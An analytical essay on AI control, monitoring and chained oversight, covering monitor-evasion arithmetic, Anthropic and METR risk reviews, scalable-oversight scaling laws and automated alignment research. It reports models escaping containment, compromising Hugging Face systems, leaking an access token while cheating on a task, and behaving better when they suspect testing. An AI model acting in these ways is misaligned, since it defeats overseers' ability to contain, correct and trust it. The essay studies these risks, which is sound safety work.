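A developer can't be sure a model is safe just because an audit found nothing wrong with it. AI control deals with this uncertainty by limiting what the model can do and monitoring it while people use its work. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that a company's safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if its models are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures.

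### Options and motives

An AI goes rogue only if it has the option and prefers it to behaving well. Carlsmith therefore separates work on an AI's motives from work on its options. A bank does both when it tries to hire honest cashiers and keeps little cash in the drawer. The second precaution limits theft even if the bank misjudges a cashier's honesty.

A model's options are also much easier to inspect than its motives, because a developer can list the computers it has permission to use but has no comparable list of motives. This ease of inspection is control's main attraction while interpretability and alignment audits remain unreliable.

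A developer can restrict its own model's *local* options, such as access to the internet or to the company's code, without outside help. Making the wider world harder for a rogue AI to exploit takes many companies and governments. Carlsmith suggests using AI to look for rogue AIs elsewhere and detect attempts to manipulate people. He adds that ordinary AIs competing in the economy would leave a rogue one fewer easy ways to gain money and influence, though he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this.

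### What control needs from each model

Unlike debate, control can work before developers have a capable helper model, because access limits and human audits don't require AI. A weak monitoring model improves on these measures, and developers have had such models for years.

But control depends on how capable the *target* is. Above some ceiling, which is the same as the danger threshold, the target can defeat the restrictions however well the developer implements them. The target also has to be capable enough for its work to be worth the effort, so control is most useful in the sweet spot between these two levels.

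The monitor has to be both trusted and capable enough to catch the target's misbehavior. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call a model trusted if developers are confident it isn't scheming, mostly because it is too weak to scheme competently. That weakness also limits what the monitor can catch, as when an older model reviews a newer one's code. If developers replace the monitor with a stronger model to keep up with the target, they eventually reach one that needs a monitor of its own.

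### What moves the two bounds

More capable targets strain control in two ways at once. They may need fewer harmful actions to achieve something terrible, and they may hide each action better. Suppose a monitor has the same chance of catching every harmful action, and the catches are independent. The chance that the target finishes without being caught is then

$$P = (1 - p)^k$$

where *p* is the chance of catching one action and *k* is the number of actions the target needs.

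| Actions the target needs | Monitor catches 20% of them | Monitor catches 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |

A monitor that misses four in five harmful actions is still good protection against a clumsy target that needs 20 of them, but it is nearly useless against a target that needs only three and hides them well. The actual protection is probably weaker than the table shows, because a target that finds a blind spot in the monitor can use it every time.

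A developer can also lower the ceiling by giving the same model more autonomy, more time or access to more systems, and can raise it by improving security. Hacking skill is a particular problem because the model can use it against the restrictions themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An isolated computer can contain such a model only as securely as its weakest component allows.

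The monitor's limit depends on how well its capabilities are elicited and how much computing power the developer gives it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity and need little computing power, then passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company racing its competitors would notice that overhead, but it seems low for a safeguard that covers every training run in which a strong model uses tools.

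How much is monitored can matter as much as how capable the monitor is. Before the change, OpenAI didn't apply this kind of monitoring to all such runs. Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It relied on AI agents to find cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, and they missed a set of transcripts. One contained an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August, while gathering material for METR.

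### Why superhuman strategies need superhuman monitoring

To catch sabotage, a monitor has to recognise what an action is for. If the target writes a known type of security flaw into a program, a weaker model can spot it. But if the target designs a new chip with a weakness that depends on physics nobody else has worked out, the monitor can read the whole design and see nothing wrong.

This problem underlies Carlsmith's doubt about controlling superintelligence. Giving the weak monitor more time helps when there is too much work to check, but much less when the monitor lacks the relevant idea. A second copy of the target might have the idea, but it might also share the target's scheming. Rejecting everything that people or trusted models can't fully verify is safer, but it discards much of the work that made a superhuman AI worth running.

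OpenAI is counting on stronger monitors. It expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", so that its safeguards improve along with the models they restrict. If this works, control will remain usable with much more capable models. But control would lose much of what distinguishes it from other techniques, because the safeguards would depend on a highly capable model whose motives people have to trust. Debate or interpretability might justify that trust, but control would then have to wait until those techniques worked.

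### The case for buying time

Proponents of control don't generally present it as a way to make superintelligence safe. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue for controlling early models that are capable enough to transform research, and think companies could do this without any fundamental breakthrough. Proponents hope people will use these models' labour to find a more lasting solution, such as a reliable way to align later models.

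The amount of labour could be very large. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment, and control lets a company safely run AI agents that do as much research as 10,000 people. In six months, the agents would do 5,000 person-years of work, which would take the 1,000 people five years. Most of it might be coding and experiments, and people would still have to check the parts that matter most. Even so, a developer that refused to run any model until it was sure of the model's motives would get none of this work.

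Control can also provide evidence of misalignment. A company that catches its model deliberately sabotaging code has found a problem that no alignment test had detected, and it can show the example to other companies and governments. That might do more for capability restraint than theoretical arguments. But the company gets this evidence only if the model's first serious attempt fails, which again requires the model to be below the capability ceiling.

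### Wentworth's objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that control research mostly addresses the wrong danger, because scheming by early powerful AI accounts for only a small part of the total risk. He thinks most of the risk comes from the much stronger systems built later, which control can't restrain. He expects the attempt to align those systems to fail mainly because early AI produces "slop", research that looks good to the people who asked for it but is subtly wrong. These errors can be unintentional, so a monitor looking for sabotage may miss them.

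The objection is partly arithmetic. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, with 5 percentage points due to early schemers and 45 to flawed research and the later systems it fails to align. Control that prevents four fifths of the catastrophes from early schemers lowers the total risk by 4 points, while a way of checking research that prevents only a fifth of the remaining catastrophes lowers it by 9.

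One reply is that the 5 could easily be 20. Nobody knows how likely early schemers are, and people who find them more likely than Wentworth does have more reason to work on control. They may also think control is the easier problem, since companies can start with ordinary computer security.

A better reply, to my mind the one that matters most for the whole plan, would be that the two risks aren't separate.

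Early AI does the research that later systems depend on, so sabotage at this stage also makes the later danger worse. Reviewers who look for deliberate flaws will also catch some honest mistakes. But they won't catch mistakes that follow from their own false assumptions, and Wentworth is right that control does little about those. The work that control lets people get from AI is useful only to the extent that they can check it.

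The incidents of 2026 suggest a different reply. Wentworth treats control as a defence against intentional scheming, but its safeguards also apply to agents that overreach while trying to finish a task, even if they have no plan to take over. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), one OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment while trying to answer a research question, and another published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

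### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own models, including Claude Mythos 5, shows how a company combines arguments about capability, motives and options. Anthropic makes these claims, among others:

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills to do harm unnoticed | Capability |
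| Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Motives |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Options |
| Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from hidden misalignment that appears everywhere | Options |

The last claim describes the case that control is designed for, and Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards there. The company's overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

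In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

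The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. It followed a similar review in May, when METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, but said that with only Anthropic's evidence it would probably have disagreed.

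A judgement that rests on a model's limited capability no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, and evaluators may not notice in time. METR couldn't put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with its hardest software tasks, and relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI could suddenly produce much more powerful systems.

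AI control also requires someone to stop when the ceiling is near. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had said in August that no pause was required if it followed the safeguards in its report. The METR review makes that position look weaker because it attributes the low risk mostly to something Anthropic is working to change.

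### OpenAI's pauses and containment

In July 2026, OpenAI learned that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking ability, which made isolation more important than usual.

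The company responded by slowing capability work while it improved its countermeasures. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

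A second failure came on September 20, when the research model mentioned above gained limited internet access. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model.

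OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal use involving tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

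OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself goes down. In the September failure, this would have saved most of the two and a half hours. It wouldn't have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. If the monitor never raises an alert, there is no decision to intervene, so the system doesn't stop the model.

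These measures raise the ceiling, but OpenAI hasn't shown how far. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases with the rigor of those in aviation as an "aspirational north star", partly because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity. An aircraft maker can test a wing beyond the loads it will meet in service, whereas OpenAI can test its containment only against existing models, and the next one may be stronger.

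## Whether each generation of models can vouch for the next

Control works only while a model is too weak to defeat the restrictions on it. To use stronger models, people have to trust them, and may no longer be able to check the models' work themselves. The usual proposal is to have each generation of models vouch for the next. A version of this problem is older than today's language models. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), work on "tiling agents" examined how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate.

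### The plan as an induction

A proof by induction shows that something is true of the number 0, and that if it is true of any number, it is true of the next one. It must then be true of them all. The chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues analyse has the same form:

1. People establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming.
2. If Agent N isn't scheming, it can help people align Agent N+1 and show that Agent N+1 isn't scheming either.
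3. So no later agent is scheming, however capable it is.

In a mathematical induction, the step from one case to the next is certain, but the step from one generation of models to the next is only probable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%.

The plan requires a trustworthy first agent, because a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research on every later agent. Each step must also be small enough that Agent N can do the research required to align Agent N+1, and errors must not build up from one agent to the next.

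Nobody has clearly shown that the first model in the chain, Agent 0, can be trusted to vouch for the next. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, and a model that is safe because it is weak can't necessarily be trusted to judge its successor.

Even a proof that Agent N+1 isn't scheming would not be enough. If that agent is going to do alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues add, assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An honest agent with poor judgement could pass every test for scheming and still produce flawed research that leads people to misjudge Agent N+2.

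People do less of the work as the chain gets longer. At first they set the targets, decide what the experiments imply and write the safety assessment. Later the agents take over much of this too, and Bowkis and colleagues compare people's remaining role to a funding body's when it judges the results of a grant.

### When people hand over

Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) is about the point at which people stop being responsible for safety in practice. For Clymer, a developer has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI software research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day do as much work as 5,000 people working eight-hour days. Someone may still have to approve the results, but only as a formality.

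Clymer thinks handing over improves safety if two conditions hold:

- **Capability:** the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires.
- **Trust:** the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, and stay at least as safe as those people until the task is done.

Both conditions compare the agents with people, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and tell their colleagues what they want to hear. This makes the standard easier to meet, but a handover could meet it and still be very dangerous if keeping people in charge were worse. Clymer says he isn't estimating the absolute risk.

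He expects capability to be the easier condition to check. A developer could watch the agents at work for several months, or leave a year of safety research out of their training data and see whether they rediscover the results. He offers four arguments for trusting the agents, which a developer could combine. The agents might be roughly aligned and able to stay that way. They might monitor each other so closely that none could misbehave without the cooperation of several others. Agents working under human control might already have done so much research on whether to hand over that further research would hardly change the answer. Or the agents might have incentives to behave, such as a promised share of the benefits from AI.

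The second argument is only a temporary defence, because Clymer expects agents to become capable enough to break out of any such arrangement. He would much rather rely on alignment.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Weaker agents are less likely to scheme, and people can check their work more easily. The first agents in charge probably shouldn't be qualitatively smarter than top human experts, although they might work more than 30 times as fast.

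### Whether mistakes shrink or grow

Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation nudges the ball, but if the nudge is small, the agents notice what has gone wrong and fix it, and the ball rolls back to the middle. Redwood Research has a similar idea, the "Basin of Good Deference", where agents are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, which means the first agents don't have to be perfect.

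A simple equation shows what this hope depends on. Let *e* be the amount of misalignment in an agent, *d* the new misalignment that each handover adds, and *r* the share of inherited misalignment that the agents find and remove:

$$e_{N+1} = (1-r)\,e_N + d$$

Suppose each handover adds 1 unit of misalignment. If the agents remove half of what they inherit, the total never rises above 2 units. If they remove a tenth, it levels off at 10, and if they remove nothing, it reaches 20 after 20 handovers and keeps rising. Repair can therefore keep misalignment within a bound, but only if agents with that much misalignment still want to fix it.

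Agents can remove only the errors they notice, so *r* is zero for a mistake that looks right to both the agents and their human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about these errors, and the bowl does not correct them.

Clymer therefore also requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than with people's failures. Otherwise, a bad but persuasive idea could spread until every copy in a population accepted it. This requirement may become harder to meet as models improve. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind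 spots if they revise it using outputs that it previously selected.

#### The argument with Yudkowsky

In the comments on Clymer's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could end up with an AI whose arguments deserve their trust. Clymer answered with an example in which developers build an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Several copies of it build and check a simulation of the same researcher working for six months, which builds one that works for a year, and so on. Each simulation only has to judge one slightly more capable than itself, and twelve doublings take the simulated work from three months to about a thousand years.

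A commenter replied that ten people can't in general do in three months what one person does in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. The commenter added that an organisation called Ought had tried a similar experiment years earlier, without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expects developers instead to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then fine-tune them on harder ones.

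Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to judging whether the next AI is safe, which raises Yudkowsky's question in another form. Clymer replied that developers could train agents to imitate how people improve their views over time. If an agent responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't badly misaligned, he expects its conclusions after a lot of thought to be about as good as theirs. But someone has to judge whether the agent's responses are reasonable, which is itself hard to supervise.

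Another comment compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government run by geniuses. Clymer agreed that control wouldn't pass along such a chain, but argued that trust could. An agent can control its successor on short tasks, and then has to trust it to build the next one.

The argument fails if the successor behaves well on short tasks because it is waiting to be put in charge of the next model. Clymer thinks preventing this is the main problem people have to solve themselves. He hopes to develop several ways of detecting such plans, train against some of them, and use the others to check whether the training worked. A commenter objected that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the plan or only the signs of it. Clymer agreed that this would take careful, even paranoid, experimentation.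 This disagreement seems the most important part of the exchange, because small steps don't help with a model that changes its behaviour on purpose.

#### Drift without a schemer

Alignment can also get worse over many rounds of training without any scheming. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models on their own answers. In each round, the model received some extra text alongside a request, then learned to answer the same way without that text. The updated model was the teacher for the next round.

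The experiment used 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra text could be as harmless as the word "Excellent". Over many rounds, Qwen3 14B's rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. The models were still as good at mathematics, so a developer watching only their capabilities would have seen nothing wrong. In tests on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the effect was worse in larger ones.

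This is a narrow experiment on small open models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found particular harmless requests that caused the problem, but randomly generated ones didn't. No agent checked the model between rounds, and an ordinary safety test would have caught the change. The result shows that *d* can be large even when every input looks benign, but it provides little evidence about *r*.

Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how it works or how hard it is to reach. In its post, one researcher guesses that, after a good start, the agents have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over other dangers. Getting that good start is most of the difficulty.

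### A model of the whole chain

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. For each game, they give every language model separate ratings as overseer and opponent, since it may be much better at one role than the other.

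These are Elo ratings, as used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The next part of the model links skill at the game to general ability, *g*. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They expect three phases. A model below some level can't play the game properly, so small gains in general ability make no difference. Above that level, its skill rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows and stops improving, as people do at noughts and crosses. In symbols,

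$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\min} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\min} + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\max} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope *m* is how many points of skill at the game a model gains per point of general ability, and it can differ between the two roles. All three phases appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

A chain with *n* steps divides the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target into *n* equal parts. The first overseer faces a slightly stronger model, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

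$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings for four games. They then estimated the chance that oversight would succeed with a target rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly the opponent | 13.5% |
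| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program has a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate does much worse than its lead over the other games suggests, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. A shorter summary by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls towards zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. The estimate for debate levels off near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

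The trends as models become more capable are somewhat more encouraging. More capable judges did better at debate, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, however, general ability helped the models that wrote the flaws more than the ones that looked for them. The overseers start with an advantage in that game but would lose that advantage against strong enough opponents.

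#### When smaller steps help

Two cases show how much depends on the game. In both, the slopes are 1 and the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They differ in the *task gap*, *D*, which is how far the target's rating as an opponent is above the first overseer's rating as an overseer. The formula becomes

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{\left(D - 400 + 400/n\right)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

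| Number of steps | Task gap of 400 | Task gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

With a task gap of 400, an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the overseer's chance of winning each one from 9% to 24%, but it has to win both, and its chance of doing so is only about 6%. Even with tiny steps, its chance at each would be close to 50%, and the more steps there are, the less likely it is to win them all.

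With a task gap of 0, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If a single step covers a 400-point gap in general ability, that advantage disappears and the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. Splitting the gap into two equal steps leaves the overseer 200 points ahead in each, with a 76% chance of winning, so the chain succeeds about 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance rises to 82% per step, but the chain is slightly less likely to succeed than with two because the overseer must win three times. However small the steps are, the overseer's chance of winning any one of them can't exceed 91%.

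Keeping the steps small is good advice only when the task favours the overseer, and even then the steps can be too small. Engels and colleagues show that in games where the overseer has an overwhelming advantage, the best step is about 174 points, whatever the total gap.

The study's mathematical model includes a penalty for every handover, even when the successor is hardly any better than its overseer. This is probably too pessimistic for small updates, such as the one from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which were 48 points apart in the study. An update that small to a trustworthy model wouldn't usually produce a completely new opponent determined to win.

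### How far to believe the figures

The experiments ran from February to April 2025 on 14 models, the strongest a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume the straight lines continue beyond the data. Today's models are far more capable, and they may be on the flat part of some curves or follow a different slope.

The link between general ability and skill at oversight may also be weaker than the model assumes. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and measured how far each fell short of the best possible performance. It found no sign that more capable models had smaller shortfalls, and several frontier models had some of the largest. With only nine models, though, the test could have detected only a large effect.

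A more basic problem is that an overseer wins the games by catching or stopping its opponent, but in the chain that beaten opponent becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Catching a misaligned model doesn't make it aligned. Somebody still has to retrain or replace it and show that the result can be trusted, and none of the four games includes that work. Engels and colleagues also had to prompt the models to act as opponents, which is a poor substitute for a model with its own reasons to deceive.

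#### Steps that aren't independent

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not be. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low. For example, if a single hidden weakness decides the result of every step, the steps all succeed or all fail. Two steps with a 76% chance each would then both succeed 76% of the time, rather than the 58% that multiplication gives.

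But an overseer that shares blind spots with the model it is checking has a lower chance of success at each step. Many pairs of models in the games came from different developers, while a real Agent N and Agent N+1 would probably share much of their training. Looking inside the models may not fix this. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), simple classifiers that read models' internal activity reduced wrong agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

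#### Failures that people can repair

The model also treats one failed step as the end of the chain. That is reasonable if the failure puts a capable schemer in charge, since the schemer would have strong reason to prevent a correction, but not if the failure is an honest mistake that people or later agents discover in time. If they could undo half the failures at each step, the two-step chain in the second case would succeed about 77% of the time instead of 58%.

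A company that keeps releasing models risks losing control each time. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how this risk accumulates. If every round of oversight has a 5% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, and a new round begins every six months, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about seven years.

Later research has done more to extend the single step of oversight than the chain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method, with formal guarantees, that is meant to let a weaker overseer hold an agent near a preset rate of violations. Such a guarantee could replace the overseer's estimated chance of winning at one step, but it wouldn't automatically carry over to the next. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out, guarantees that hold for one system need checking again when a revised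 version starts choosing its own successors.

### The links that exist now

Developers already build parts of a chain in which each generation of models vouches for the next. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes using existing language models to evaluate their successors as standard practice. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 is closer to a real link in the chain, although people chose the failures and the audit.

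Alignment doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next, even by a developer's own measures. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Developers can fix a small regression that an audit catches, but it is also a reason not to assume that each generation will be at least as aligned as the last.

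*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge their own work too leniently, especially when the code is wrong or the action is harmful. Using the previous generation of models as the checker might reduce this bias, but an older model is usually less capable than the one it evaluates.

Developers can correct an AI judge's biases by comparing some of its verdicts with answers they know to be right. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner et al.) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this method can't reduce the number of known answers they need by more than half. A developer that would need 1,000 without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, and in practice the reduction was smaller. Developers can collect that many for mathematics problems, but nobody has even one known answer about whether a model capable of turning on its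 developers would do so.

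## Whether help with safety arrives before help with capabilities

A model that can help assess its successor can usually help build it too. This is a problem even for a safety tool that becomes possible well before AI is dangerous, because the models that make the tool possible also speed up AI development, which leaves less time to build the tool.

Suppose a tool takes researchers a year to build, and a year of progress at the old pace separates the first model able to help with it from the first dangerous one. If AI speeds up neither kind of research, the tool is ready just in time. If AI doubles the pace of capability progress, the danger arrives after six months. If the pace then keeps doubling every six months, the danger arrives after about four and a half. Whether the tool is ready by then depends on how much of the safety work AI can speed up:

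| Share of the safety work that AI does ten times faster | Months to build the tool |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Half | 6.6 |
| Four fifths | 3.4 |

Speeding up half the work isn't quite enough in either case, because the other half takes six months by itself.

Carlsmith worries that AI may help with alignment research later than with capabilities research, and that there may be too little time and too little investment. He considers these practical worries extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them. He gives two reasons to expect AI's help to arrive unevenly. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train models on and few experts to give feedback. Models also tend to be best at the jobs developers have worked hardest to prepare them for, with suitable tools, interfaces and training, and someone has to do this work for alignment research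 too.

### Why capability research may be easier to automate

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation favours capability research because capability results are easier to score. Tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning give an agent a number to improve, and developers can use similar tests as rewards in training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score.

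A model that can't solve a problem has trouble faking the solution, but a misaligned model may be able to fake good behaviour. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read the model's internal activity detected signs in 29% of transcripts that it suspected it was being tested, though it wrote this down in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, so the model's good results were partly due to its recognising the tests.

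Lermen overstates the contrast somewhat. Models do cheat on coding tests, and a capability researcher who trusts the score can waste months. But code that only passes its tests eventually fails in use, and then the researcher can fix the problem.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research generalized this point about recovery. Companies can eventually measure capability by revenue, or later by the world's production of chips and electricity, but people have to rely on their own judgement to measure alignment. Developers can also retry a failed capability project, but they may not be able to recover from an alignment failure. The commenter concluded that capability research might be inherently easier to automate. If so, work on automated alignment wouldn't change that, and the least worried developers would push ahead unless laws or social pressure stopped them.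 Carlsmith basically agreed, and he thinks capability restraint is important even if people manage to automate alignment research.

He had been somewhat reassured that companies also want AI to do other work that is hard to judge, such as devising business strategies. Another commenter doubted that this would help. An owner could give an AI $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if it makes $1 billion and passes a year of fraud checks. The owner wouldn't need to judge business plans well, only to hire competent lawyers and accountants and wait. Companies could automate much of the economy this way without learning to evaluate research whose failures appear too late.

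Carlsmith's essay points out that rewards like this are slow and scarce, which makes them hard to train on. The commenter answered that people went to the Moon without having practised on earlier Moon landings. That shows an intelligent agent can succeed at a long project without training on similar ones, but not that developers will soon have such an agent. The commenter also conceded that an AI able to earn $1 billion by itself could probably steal the button.

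### Reasons safety research might keep up

The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that agents make rapid progress on safety problems too, once someone has written a good test. So safety work is harder to score than capabilities work partly because people have turned less of it into tests. Lermen accepts that parts of interpretability, for example, have benchmarks.

Safety research may also need less computing power than capability research. If a shortage of chips holds back capability research, extra AI labour would then speed up safety research more. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments are equally important, ten times as much labour produces discoveries about 3.2 times as fast if the number of experiments stays the same. If labour counted for four fifths of the input in safety research, the same increase would speed it up 6.3 times. The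 four fifths is a made-up figure, and some safety research needs a lot of computing power. For example, Carlsmith suggests that if ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces schemers, researchers might have to try many kinds of pretraining to find one that doesn't.

Companies also have commercial reasons to improve models' scientific judgement. In the same discussion, a commenter described two sets of measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, one giving about a millisecond and the other about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, one set measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two neurons, which isn't the same as reabsorption. A drug company would pay for an AI that notices such mistakes, and the same skill would help with empirical alignment research, though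 less with conceptual research.

Machine-checked proofs could favour defence. An attacker needs only one flaw in a program, and testing can't show that none are left. A proof, however, can rule out a whole class of flaws. If AI makes such proofs quick to write, developers could secure the computers that hold their models before those models are good enough at hacking to escape. A proof wouldn't stop a model from persuading an employee to let it out, though, and nobody knows how to state "this model is honest" as a theorem.

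### How much research AI does now

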